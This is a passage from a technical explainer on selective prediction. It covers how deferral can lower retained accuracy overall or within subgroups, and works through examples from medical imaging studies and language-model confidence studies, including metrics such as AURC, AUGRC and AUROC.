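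Retained accuracy is even less sensitive. If the first simulated curve described a model's accuracy at each level of confidence, retained accuracy would start at 50%, rise to 53.7% at 83% coverage, fall to 50% at 50% coverage, and then climb towards 100%. A 28-point fall in marginal accuracy would produce a violation of less than four points, because retained accuracy averages over all the kept cases.

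A failed test does not prove a violation either. With enough data, the four blocks above would fail the test even though retained accuracy never drops. After a rejection, the analyst still has to compare the suspicious region with the more confident cases above it.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A sweep over 20 coverages has 190 pairs of points, and an analyst who reports the largest drop has in effect compared them all. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) face the same problem with learning curves, which plot a model's error against the amount of training data. They measure a violation as the largest change in the wrong direction between any two points. Earlier work compared only neighbouring points, which can miss a slow decline. They then test that one pair with a one-sided paired test and a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of possible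 pairs. About 14% of their curves significantly violated the expected shape, almost twice the previous estimate, though that figure also includes curves with the wrong curvature.

The method needs one change for deferral. Yan and colleagues trained each model many times on different splits of the data, which gave them repeated measurements at each point. A single model with a single test set gives only one measurement at each point, so the paired bootstrap or the comparison of kept and deferred cases has to replace their test.

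For 190 pairs, a 5% significance level becomes 0.026% per pair, and a drop must be about 3.5 times its standard error to count. Ten subgroups bring the total to 1,900 comparisons, and a drop must then be about four times its standard error. The drop from 80% to 76.7% would be significant in a single test planned in advance, but not in a search over the whole curve. The *Holm correction*, which Traub and colleagues use, is somewhat less strict. It applies the full Bonferroni penalty only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the larger ones.

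Choosing a threshold involves a similar search. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) applies the Bonferroni correction to every candidate threshold, so the error limit holds whichever one the search selects. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes on the calibration data, which removes thresholds that pass only by luck.

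The correction reduces statistical power least when there are few comparisons. An analyst could name three coverages and a few subgroups before seeing the results, or search for violations in one half of the data and test the largest in the other half. The second approach, however, halves subgroups that may already be too small.

### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers often summarise a whole sweep in one number. The most common is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), for which lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, calculate it for N cases without ties as the average selective risk over the most confident one, two, three and so on, up to all N:

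- AURC = (1/N) × Σ R(i), where R(i) is the error rate among the i most confident cases

A random order gives an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, the baseline that *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses.

An error on the most confident case counts in every term of this average, and the first terms divide it by very few cases. With ten cases, an error in first place adds 29 times as much to the area as an error in last place. Traub and colleagues consider this weighting excessive. On CIFAR-10, a few confident errors gave one method a worse AURC than another method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking.

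Their alternative, the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC), counts the errors the system keeps as a share of all cases, including the deferred ones. Traub and colleagues relate it to accuracy a and to the *AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions*, which is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one:

- AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

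In the ten-case list from earlier, a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one in 20 of 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83 and the AUGRC is 0.12. On five of six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which three of the 13 confidence scores ranked highest. But AUGRC is worse than AURC for finding violations, because it is the area under the curve of Chow's error rate, which never shows a violation.

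None of these numbers describes the shape of the accuracy-coverage curve. For example, two scores could come from models that are both 86.5% accurate overall, with cases in random order within each block.

| Block of cases, most confident first | Block accuracy, score A | Retained accuracy down to this block, A | Block accuracy, score B | Retained accuracy down to this block, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
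| First 10% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Next 50% | 99% | 97.5% | 90% | 90.8% |
| Next 20% | 90% | 95.6% | 85% | 89.4% |
| Last 20% | 50% | 86.5% | 75% | 86.5% |

Score A is better on all three summary metrics, with an AURC of 0.057 against 0.090 for score B, an AUGRC of 0.029 against 0.051, and an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.64. With score B, however, accuracy rises at every step as coverage falls, while with score A it drops by 7.5 points between 60% and 10% coverage. Score A is clearly the better choice for a system that keeps 60% of cases, but score B is better for one that keeps only the 10% with the highest confidence scores.

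Areas also depend on choices that papers do not always report. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* leaves open whether the original study measured its area over all coverages or only up to 73.7%. On those 300 problems, a perfect ranking would score about 0.01 over the shorter range, but the original study reported 0.068. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) proves that the usual estimates of AURC are biased in finite samples. The bias generally shrinks with more data, so a difference in area between a small subgroup and a large one may partly reflect their sizes.

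### Ranking error

Rabanser and Papernot examine each coverage separately. Their *selective classification gap* is the distance at coverage c between the actual curve and the upper bound set by a perfect order. They bound the measured gap by a sum of five terms:

- *Bayes noise*: the correct label is partly a matter of chance.
- *Approximation error*: the model is worse than the best possible classifier.
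- *Ranking error*: the system keeps the wrong cases.
- *Statistical noise*: the evaluation set is finite.
- *Residual slack*: training was imperfect, or the data have changed since.

To define ranking error, let η(x) be the probability that the model's prediction for input x is right. The best possible ranking would keep the cases with the highest η. Then:

- ranking error at c = average η over the best share c of cases − average η over the cases kept

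With score A, ranking error is zero at 60% coverage, because the system keeps the block with 99% accuracy and cases with 90% accuracy, and no other choice would do better. At 10% coverage, ranking error is 9 points, because the system keeps cases with 90% accuracy when it could have kept cases with 99%.

By this definition, only ranking error can cause a violation in a whole population. Retained accuracy equals accuracy under the best ranking minus the ranking error, and accuracy under the best ranking never falls as coverage shrinks. If retained accuracy falls, the ranking error must have grown by more than accuracy under the best ranking rose. Noisy labels and a weak model lower the curve, but they cannot make it fall as coverage shrinks unless they also disturb the ranking. Ranking error does not always cause a violation, however. The blocks with accuracies of 95%, 70%, 80% and 50% have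 a ranking error of 5 points at half coverage, and their curve still rises throughout.

The same argument applies within a subgroup if the best ranking is taken over that subgroup's cases alone. In practice η is unknown because each case has only one outcome, so the ranking error has to be estimated with a second model or by averaging over bins. Rabanser and Papernot's term for statistical noise depends on the size of the whole evaluation set, so it stays the same as coverage falls. But the standard error of retained accuracy depends on the number of cases kept, and is about three times as large at 10% coverage as at full coverage.

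### When the metric is not an average over cases

Retained accuracy follows the marginal-accuracy rule because it is an average over cases. Some other common metrics are not. The usual AUROC of a classifier, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, is an average over pairs, so deferring one case removes many comparisons at once. (It is a different quantity from the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions.)

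*AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) tested deferral on a dataset for predicting which borrowers would be in financial distress within two years. Only 6.7% of the test cases were positive. When the system deferred the cases whose most likely class had the lowest probability, accuracy and AUROC moved in opposite directions.

| Target coverage | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of kept cases that are positive |
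|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.2% | 0.861 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 96.7% | 0.784 | 3.4% |
| 75% | 98.0% | 0.738 | 2.1% |

The model is most confident about borrowers it predicts are safe, so the system keeps those and defers most of the people who will get into difficulty. The distressed borrowers who remain are mainly ones the model wrongly predicted to be safe, and it ranks them poorly. The rise in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because at 75% coverage, predicting "no distress" for every remaining borrower would be right 97.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the model.

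Pugnana and Ruggieri also designed a deferral rule to improve AUROC. With that rule, AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.904 over the same range of target coverages, while accuracy barely changed, from 93.8% to 93.9%. Whether deferral appears to work on these data therefore depends on the metric and on whether the rule was designed to improve it.

The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found, can also fall while accuracy rises. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true positives, FP false positives and FN false negatives. Suppose that among 1,000 cases a model has 40 true positives, 20 false positives, 40 false negatives and 900 true negatives. Its accuracy is 94% and its F1 is 57%. The system then defers 100 cases, made up of 30 true positives, 15 false positives, 15 false negatives and 40 true negatives. Accuracy on the other 900 rises to 96.7%,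 but F1 falls to 40% because the system has deferred three-quarters of the true positives.

The comparison of kept and deferred cases works for any loss averaged over cases, including squared error and cost-weighted error. For AUROC and F1, a bin's value does not determine whether the curve rises or falls. The analyst has to recalculate the metric on all the kept cases at each coverage, and a paired bootstrap can then test the difference between two coverages.

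## Can the average curve itself go the wrong way?

Even across a whole test set, accuracy on the predictions a system keeps can fall as it defers more. Researchers have reported large drops when a model is applied to a population unlike its training data and when a language model rates its own answers. The evidence for the first setting is strong. The most dramatic drop in the second probably results from how the test counted unanswered questions.

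### Retinal images from a second country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extends the experiment of Leibig and colleagues to images that differ from the training data. Its RETINA Benchmark compares six kinds of neural network, each used alone and in an ensemble of three, for a total of 12 methods. The networks predict whether a photograph shows moderate or worse retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend sending a patient to an eye specialist. The uncertainty score is predictive entropy.

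In the first test, the networks trained on eyes with at most moderate disease and then graded 3,524 images of more severe disease. Accuracy rose steadily as more images were referred. With Monte Carlo dropout, it rose from 86.4% with none referred to 99.5% with half referred and 100% with 70% referred. All 12 methods were more accurate at 50% referral than at zero, and more so at 70%, although the weakest rose only from 54.4% to 60.6%. This change was probably easy for the networks because severe disease often has the same signs as moderate disease, only stronger.

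The second test was harder because the networks trained on 35,126 photographs from the United States but graded 2,929 noisier ones from India, taken of different patients with different cameras. The table shows four of the 12 methods at three referral rates.

| Method | AUROC at 0%, 50% and 70% referral | Accuracy at 0%, 50% and 70% referral |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.92, 0.80, 0.55 | 86.2%, 87.6%, 85.4% |
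| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.94, 0.87, 0.65 | 86.8%, 88.1%, 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.94, 0.91, 0.67 | 87.5%, 92.4%, 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference (a Bayesian network) | 0.91, 0.94, 0.93 | 84.1%, 92.1%, 92.7% |

For 10 of the 12 methods, AUROC was lower with 70% of images referred than with none. Band and colleagues treat random referral as the worst case, but it leaves the expected AUROC unchanged, so a score that lowers AUROC is worse than random referral.

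Accuracy held up better, rising for all 12 methods up to 50% referral and then falling for six of them between 50% and 70%. The deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.1%, which means it had been right on about 96% of the images referred in that step. In a test set of this size, the gap between 96% and 90% is more than four times its standard error, so noise is unlikely to explain it. But another of the six drops was only 0.3 points, which is better described as no gain. Only the single ordinary network ended up less accurate than it had been with no referral.

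The usual evaluation would not have revealed the problem. With no referral, all 12 methods had a higher AUROC on the Indian images than on the American ones, and nearly all met the British National Health Service's standard for automated screening.

For ten of the twelve methods, a random Indian image was more likely than not to have a lower uncertainty score than a random American one, even though the networks were less accurate on the Indian images. The two exceptions, mean-field variational inference and its ensemble, were also the only methods whose AUROC was higher at 70% referral than at zero. Twelve related methods are too few to establish a rule, but comparing the scores needs no labels, so a clinic could check for this warning sign before using a model.

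A small labelled sample from the new population also helped. Band and colleagues used 733 Indian images, together with American ones, to choose each network's training settings, but did not train the networks on those 733 images. Accuracy on the Indian test images improved and rose faster over the first half of the referral range.

### Confident false positives

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, looked for the cause. With their baseline network, AUROC on the Indian images fell from 0.91 when half were referred to 0.82 when 70% were. Accuracy also dipped, but less.

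They summarised each curve by averaging the metric over referral rates from 0% to 95%. Under random referral, this average should equal the value with no referral. The baseline's AUROC was 0.94 with no referral but averaged only 0.86, while its accuracy was 86% with no referral and averaged 90%. So referral improved accuracy over most of the range, even though the curve was not monotone.

This happened because referral removed most of the errors where the network missed disease in an Indian image, which usually had high uncertainty, but kept many false positives, which had low uncertainty. Some false positives had even lower uncertainty than any correct "healthy" prediction, so raising the referral rate removed correct "healthy" predictions while these errors stayed. This hurt AUROC more than accuracy because AUROC compares diseased eyes with healthy ones, and the false positives made up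 a growing share of the few healthy eyes left.

Srivastava and colleagues first tried two existing remedies: REMEDIS, a training method designed to help medical-imaging models work on new populations, and Monte Carlo dropout. Neither prevented the drops, nor did combining them. With REMEDIS, the network's AUROC on the Indian images was 0.95 before any referral but averaged only 0.82 across referral rates.

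The likely reason is a step of REMEDIS in which the network learns from unlabelled images. It learns to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and different images differently. Contrast and resolution are easy ways to tell images apart, and both differ between countries. After this step, the network's representations separated American from Indian images more clearly than healthy from diseased ones.

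### Two repairs that worked

The simpler fix is *split referral*, in which the system ranks its "healthy" and "diseased" predictions separately, then refers the same share of each. Suppose a model's predictions fall into four equal-sized blocks.

| Prediction | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.95 | 85% |
| Diseased | 0.85 | 75% |
| Healthy | 0.75 | 99% |
| Healthy | 0.65 | 95% |

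Accuracy is 88.5% with no referral. Ordinary referral of the less confident half removes both "healthy" blocks and lowers accuracy to 80%. Split referral removes the less confident half of each list and raises accuracy to 92%.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that this works under a fairly weak condition. Let K₀ and K₁ be the shares of "healthy" and "diseased" predictions, and let P₀(c) and P₁(c) be the accuracy of each list when the system keeps a share c of it. Retained accuracy is then:

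- A(c) = K₀ × P₀(c) + K₁ × P₁(c)

The condition is that disease becomes more common as the predicted probability of disease rises. If so, the less confident predictions in each list are also less accurate, and P₀ and P₁ both rise as c falls. K₀ and K₁ stay fixed because the system refers the same share of each list, so overall accuracy must rise too. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated. In the example, the model is overconfident about disease and underconfident about health, but disease is still more common at each higher predicted probability.

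The second repair is to train a *domain-adversarial network*, which has an extra component that predicts which dataset an image came from. The main network is trained to make those predictions less accurate, which pushes it to ignore features that differ between the datasets. This training requires images from the new population but not their diagnoses.

Srivastava and colleagues compared ten methods on the retinal images and on chest X-rays. For the X-rays, they trained the models to detect five conditions in one collection and tested them on another, in which the conditions were much rarer. They therefore used *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative ones. Only split referral and the domain-adversarial network had average curves that rose steadily on both tasks.

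| Method | Indian retinal images: average accuracy | Average AUROC | New chest X-rays: average balanced accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.7% | 0.87 | 75.4% | 0.84 |
| Split referral | 94.4% | 0.96 | 84.4% | 0.88 |
| Domain-adversarial network | 96.0% | 0.98 | 84.6% | 0.88 |

Most of the domain-adversarial network's gain on the retinal images came from better ranking. With no referral, it was right on 88.7% of them, only slightly more than the baseline's 87.8%. Its average AUROC on the American images fell from 0.93 to 0.90. Split referral left performance on the American images almost unchanged and needed no retraining, but it requires enough cases from the new population to set a separate threshold for each list.

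### Asking a language model whether its answer is right

A language model can produce a confidence score by judging its own answer. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested this with five small open models. Each model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question, and a second prompt then asked whether that answer was correct. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False".

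The result depended heavily on the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult questions that call for knowledge and reasoning, Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 60.2% at full coverage to 72.9% at 80% coverage and 87.9% at 50%. For comparison, Phalod ranked the same answers by the probability the model originally gave them, averaged over the answer's length. That curve was nearly flat, reaching only 63.8% at 50% coverage.

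On TruthfulQA, the other set, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-7B's self-check raised accuracy only from 52.9% to 64.9% at 50% coverage. With TinyLlama, the smallest model, the ranking was backwards, and a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one only 36% of the time. TinyLlama's average error rate over all coverages was 81%, compared with about 74% for a random order.

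Low accuracy alone does not explain the reversal. TinyLlama was right about equally often on both sets (27.9% on ARC-Challenge and 26.5% on TruthfulQA), but its self-check on ARC-Challenge was slightly better than chance. Phalod suggests that a model's self-check may catch reasoning errors but miss fluent falsehoods. This explanation remains a guess because the two sets differ in many other ways.

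Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, found similar variation when they used this kind of self-check as a baseline. They tested four open models on four sets of questions. The prediction rejection ratio, where 0 means no better than random, was below zero in three of the 16 combinations and between 0 and 0.07 in another four. The lowest value was −0.11, for Mistral-7B answering trivia questions from memory. Ranking by the probability of the answer itself gave 0.78 for the same model and questions, so a model with a poor self-check can still have a useful confidence signal.

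### Twenty models that could keep or withdraw their answers

In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) applied a coarser score to 20 models available in early 2026. Each model answered 524 questions. After each answer, it had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet that the answer was correct. These replies form a four-level confidence score, from 3 for "keep" and "bet" down to 0 for "withdraw" and "no bet".

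At 50% coverage, 17 of the 20 models were more accurate than at full coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and 98.7% of those kept at 30% coverage, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.8% over the same range.

Before drawing the curves, Cacioli screened the models for whether their "keep" and "withdraw" replies tracked correctness, and 14 passed. In six of these 14, accuracy dips between 80% and 50% coverage, although Cacioli describes accuracy in the 14 as rising steadily. The largest dip is 1.1 points, which is small enough to be noise.

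Two models that failed the screen gave replies with almost no information about which answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and these were no more accurate (94.3%) than the ones it withdrew (94.4%). Qwen 80B Think withdrew only five of its 524 answers. Cacioli describes both curves as flat.

DeepSeek-R1 seemed to go badly wrong. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 55.1% at 30% and 11.3% at 10%, and its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.031, close to the worst possible value. Converting the rates that Cacioli reports back into counts gives the following:

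| Reply | Answers | Scored as right | Retained accuracy down to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, bet | 77 | 6 | 7.8% |
| Keep, no bet | 18 | 18 | 25.3% |
| Withdraw, bet | 171 | 166 | 71.4% |
| Withdraw, no bet | 258 | 257 | 85.3% |

These counts reproduce the AUROC of 0.031. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) lists the same 77 and 171 answers but shows zero for both "no bet" rows, which leaves out 276 of the 524.

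### Was DeepSeek-R1 really confident in its errors?

The inversion comes almost entirely from 71 responses that R1 kept and bet on but that the test scored as wrong. R1 probably never answered these questions.

On one of the test's six tracks, a model could answer each of 72 questions directly, ask for a hint, or decline for a quarter of the credit (Cacioli, 2026, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*). R1 declined 71 times. It made no errors on four of the other five tracks, so its errors must have come from this track and one other. The match between its 71 refusals and 71 confident errors suggests that the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer, and that R1's "keep" and "bet" applied to its decision to decline.

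If that is right, the inversion disappears when this track is removed. On the other 452 questions, R1 was right 98.7% of the time, and all 24 of the answers it kept were correct. This reading is based on arithmetic, and the published item-level data could confirm it. A system that followed R1's replies would then throw away more than 400 correct answers, instead of presenting mostly errors, which is the problem Cacioli describes.

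It is still unclear why R1 withdrew so many correct answers. Cacioli proposes that step-by-step reasoning raises enough doubts to make the model cautious about everything. But Qwen 80B Think also reasons step by step, and it kept 99% of its answers.

R1 may instead have misinterpreted "withdraw". It withdrew 37% of its correct answers while betting that they were correct, a combination that no other model gave on more than 0.6% of questions. Prompt wording can affect results. In Phalod's experiment, changing the self-check prompt raised a small Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62. Cacioli asked each model each question only once, with one wording, so the results can't separate R1's confidence from its interpretation of the prompt.

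### Ties can create a rise or a fall

A four-level score gives a curve at most four real points, and Cacioli does not state a rule for ordering the answers with tied scores between those points.

For R1, 10% coverage means 53 answers, but 77 answers tie for the top score. Six of those 77 are correct, and the sort must have placed all six among the first 53 to give the reported accuracy of 11.3% (6 of 53). Ordering the tied answers at random would give 7.8% on average. The difference is small here because nearly all the tied answers count as wrong.

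Ties matter more when a model gives the same reply to almost everything. Qwen 80B Think's accuracy supposedly rises by 3.6 points at 50% coverage, even though it withdrew only five answers. Its AUROC is 0.518, so if ties were broken at random, the expected gain would be only about half a point. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from the order of the questions in the data file.

The same problem probably affects Gemma 3 1B, a very small model whose accuracy rises by 12.6 points at 50% coverage despite an AUROC just below 0.5. Cacioli attributes this rise to the model's low starting accuracy of 60.3%, but low starting accuracy alone does not make a curve rise.

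Scores with more levels can also bunch together. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (October 2026) reports that with one method of obtaining confidence, accuracy stayed near 52% at every coverage because the confidence values were so compressed, while two other methods reached about 84% at 30% coverage. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, cites earlier research that found a model's stated confidence can collapse to nearly a single value in languages with little training text.

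One way to handle ties is to report the best result that any ordering of them could give. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) does this when comparing language models' confidence with an external check on diagnoses of rare diseases. If the confidence score still does worse than the external check, the order of the ties cannot be the reason.

### Larger models and low starting accuracy

Larger models do not reliably rank their answers better. Cacioli measured how much more often each model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. On the track designed to test this, the gap grew with size among the GPT-5.4 models, shrank among the Qwen models and stayed about the same among the Gemma models. The Qwen models also differed in their training, so size may not be the cause of their shrinking gap.

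On rare diseases, model size did seem to help. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports an AUROC for stated confidence of 0.57 and 0.51 in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but 0.78 and 0.91 in those with 14 and 32 billion. Even so, the most confident 10% of the largest model's answers were far less accurate than a safe system would need, because so few of its answers on the rarest diseases were right overall.

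The small models' curves could rise at every step and still be of little use, because even with a perfect ranking these models could have reached 50% accuracy on only 1.5% to 9.2% of the rarest cases.

### Results by type of question

Cacioli also calculated the AUROC separately for each of the six tracks. The table shows four of the models that passed the overall screen.

| Track | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen Coder 480B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
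|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rules about invented words | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Judging claims and the limits of its knowledge | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Social reasoning | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Attention | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Comparing quantities and switching tasks | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Deciding whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

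All four models that passed were near or below chance on at least one track. Cacioli writes that each had at least one track below 0.55, which is slightly too strong because Qwen Coder's lowest value is 0.558.

Many of these figures are based on very few errors. Haiku got only one of the 60 attention questions wrong. Its AUROC of 0.47 there would result if the wrong answer tied with 55 of the 59 correct ones for the top confidence score. Sonnet's 0.97 for comparing quantities and switching tasks is based on two errors. The table is therefore weak evidence that any particular model's confidence fails on a particular track.

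Six questions with deliberately misleading options, from the track on invented words, give clearer evidence. Cacioli reports that 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, and that they kept and bet on their answer every time. Because these errors have the highest possible confidence score, the system defers every less confident answer before it reaches them. Six errors barely affect a curve based on 524 questions, but on those six questions alone, accuracy would be zero at every threshold.

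## How can the average improve while a subgroup gets worse?

A subgroup affects average accuracy only in proportion to its share of the cases the system keeps. A small subgroup can therefore get much worse while the average improves. The average can also improve simply because the system defers more cases from a weak subgroup.

The average can improve while a subgroup gets worse because the score may not detect errors equally well in every subgroup. If it did, the weakest subgroup should gain the most from deferral. As the Stanford AI Lab explainer describes, deferral that raises average accuracy must remove errors more often than correct predictions, and errors are most common in the weakest subgroup. For example, if a system keeps 60% of the correct predictions and 20% of the wrong ones in every subgroup, a subgroup that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 82%, while one that starts at 90% reaches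 96%.

### The average as a mixture

Let π_g be subgroup g's share of all cases, c_g(τ) its coverage at confidence threshold τ, and A_g(τ) its retained accuracy. Then:

- overall coverage: c(τ) = Σ π_g c_g(τ)
- subgroup g's share of the kept cases: w_g(τ) = π_g c_g(τ) / c(τ)
- overall retained accuracy: A(τ) = Σ w_g(τ) A_g(τ)

When the threshold rises from τ to τ′, the change in the average splits into two sums:

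- A(τ′) − A(τ) = Σ w_g(τ) [A_g(τ′) − A_g(τ)] + Σ [w_g(τ′) − w_g(τ)] A_g(τ′)

The first sum is the change within subgroups. The second is the change in composition, which is positive when the system drops proportionally more cases from the weaker subgroups. (Using the new shares in the first sum and the old accuracies in the second would divide the same total slightly differently.)

The composition term disappears if every subgroup has the same coverage. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that this happens at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of subgroup membership. They also calculate how far a subgroup's coverage lags behind overall coverage, averaged over the whole sweep:

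- average lag = (1 − π_g) × (½ − AUROC_g)

Here AUROC_g is the probability that a random case from the subgroup has higher confidence than a random case from outside it.

### An example in counts

Suppose a test set has 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B, and the model is either confident or uncertain about each.

| Cases | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, confident | 600 | 588 | 98% |
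| Group A, uncertain | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Group B, confident | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Group B, uncertain | 50 | 45 | 90% |

With no deferral, the model is right on 878 of 1,000 cases, or 87.8%. If the system defers the 350 uncertain cases, the model is right on 623 of the other 650, and average accuracy rises to 95.8%. Accuracy for group A rises from 88.7% to 98%, but accuracy for group B falls from 80% to 70%.

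The marginal-accuracy rule explains why overall accuracy rose while group B's fell. Predictions on the 350 deferred cases were 73% accurate, well below the overall average, so deferring them raised accuracy on the remaining cases. But predictions on the 50 deferred cases from group B were 90% accurate, above that group's average, so deferring them lowered the group's accuracy.

Of the eight-point gain, 7.4 points come from accuracy changes within the groups: group A adds 8.4, and group B's ten-point drop subtracts only 1.0. The other 0.6 comes from composition, because group B's share of the kept cases falls from 10% to 7.7%. With the same accuracies, this deferral would raise the average until group B made up about 59% of all cases.

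### When composition does all the work

The average can rise even if every subgroup gets worse. Suppose group A has 500 cases at 90% accuracy and group B has 500 at 60%, for an average of 75%. The system keeps 400 cases from group A, of which 356 are correct (89%), and 100 from group B, of which 59 are correct (59%). Accuracy falls by one percentage point in each group, but the average rises to 83% because most of the kept cases come from the more accurate group.

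This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship between two variables reverses when the population is split into parts. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) also describes a variant, Yule's association paradox, in which two variables are unrelated within each part but related in the whole population. In deferral, this would mean that average accuracy rises as more predictions are deferred, while accuracy within every subgroup stays the same.

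Changing the mix of subgroups cannot raise the average above the accuracy of the best subgroup, because the average is a weighted mean. If overall retained accuracy is higher than every subgroup's accuracy without deferral, at least one subgroup must have improved. In the first example, overall retained accuracy is 95.8%, while the subgroups had 88.7% and 80% without deferral. At least one of them therefore improved, but the average doesn't show whether the other did.

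*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on AI and discrimination, links disadvantaged groups' lower accuracy after deferral to the concentration of uncertainty in under-represented groups. That concentration explains why a group loses coverage, but accuracy on the group's remaining cases can fall only if the score also ranks cases badly within the group.

### The same effect with normal margins

The second example uses margins instead of counts. Suppose 90% of cases have normally distributed margins with a mean of 1, and the other 10% have a mean of −0.5. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

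| Threshold | Overall coverage | Average accuracy | Large group | Small group | Small group's share of kept cases | Small group's share of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 30.9% | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 51% | 89.9% | 95.6% | 17.8% | 7.4% | 60% |
| 2 | 15% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 8.5% | 4.8% | 85% |

The small group's accuracy falls steadily because it starts below one half, as expected from Proposition 1 for margins of this shape. Average accuracy rises 11.1 points between thresholds 0 and 1. About nine of those points come from accuracy changes within the groups, and about two come from the changing mix of groups among the predictions that remain.

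At a threshold of 2, only about 5% of the kept predictions are wrong, but 85% of those errors fall on a group that makes up a tenth of the population (last column). Jones and colleagues prove that raising the threshold increases the weaker group's share of the remaining errors and reduces its share of the remaining correct predictions whenever two groups' margins have the same symmetric, log-concave shape (such as a normal distribution) and differ only in their mean.

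These examples assume that the score works badly in one group. Four mechanisms can cause this, and they do not all produce the same curve.

### A misleading cue makes errors confident

Doctors often treat pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with a chest drain, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. According to the Stanford AI Lab explainer, such a model will tend to miss patients who have the fluid but no drain yet. These patients most need a diagnosis because no one has treated them. The absence of a drain can also make the model confident in its wrong answer.

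To see how this affects the curve, suppose the margin starts with evidence from the object itself, which varies around a mean of μ. The cue then adds a fixed amount k when it points to the right answer and subtracts k when it points to the wrong one. The two groups therefore have mean margins of μ + k and μ − k. With μ = 0.25 and k = 0.75, these means are 1 and −0.5, as in the normal example.

If the evidence is normally distributed, deferral lowers accuracy in the mismatched group whenever the cue is stronger than the average evidence from the object (k greater than μ). With a weaker cue, accuracy in that group rises with deferral but starts lower than in the other group.

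The curve can also rise and then fall if the cue strongly misleads the model in only some cases. Suppose 80% of a subgroup's cases have a mean margin of 1 and 20% have a mean of −2. The subgroup's accuracy rises from 68% to 70% as the threshold goes from 0 to 0.5, then drops to 56% at a threshold of 2. Early deferrals remove ordinary uncertain errors, but the confident errors caused by the cue remain.

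Sahoo and colleagues observed both directions in one set of images, Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They tested three networks that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They measured confidence as the gap between a network's raw outputs for its two most likely classes.

| Descriptions given to OpenAI's CLIP network | Average accuracy at 90% and 70% target coverage | Accuracy in the worst group |
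|---|---|---|
| "Waterbird" and "landbird" | 72.1%, 75.4% | 42.8%, 39.2% |
| Names of 200 species | 87.4%, 93.1% | 69.4%, 76.0% |

The other two networks followed the same pattern. The worst group's accuracy was below 50% with the two general descriptions and fell further with more deferral, whereas with the species names it was above 50% and rose. This fits the simple model if species names help the network use evidence from the bird, although the descriptions may also have changed the margins in other ways.

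Sahoo and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the background affects confidence. They pasted the same bird onto different backgrounds and measured how much the network's preference for its original answer changed. With species names, switching between land and water changed this preference 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. They caution that artefacts in the composite pictures and other differences between scenes limit how far this proves cause and effect.

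### The score fits the majority

A misleading cue distorts both the prediction and its confidence, but in a toy regression by Shah and colleagues, only the uncertainty score fails. The system predicts x₁ + x₂, which is the best possible prediction in both groups. Noise grows with x₂ in the majority and shrinks with x₂ in the minority. The uncertainty score mostly follows the majority's pattern, so the system defers minority cases that it predicts well.

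Group composition has no effect here because the inputs have the same distribution in both groups and the score depends only on the inputs. Any threshold therefore keeps the same share of each group.

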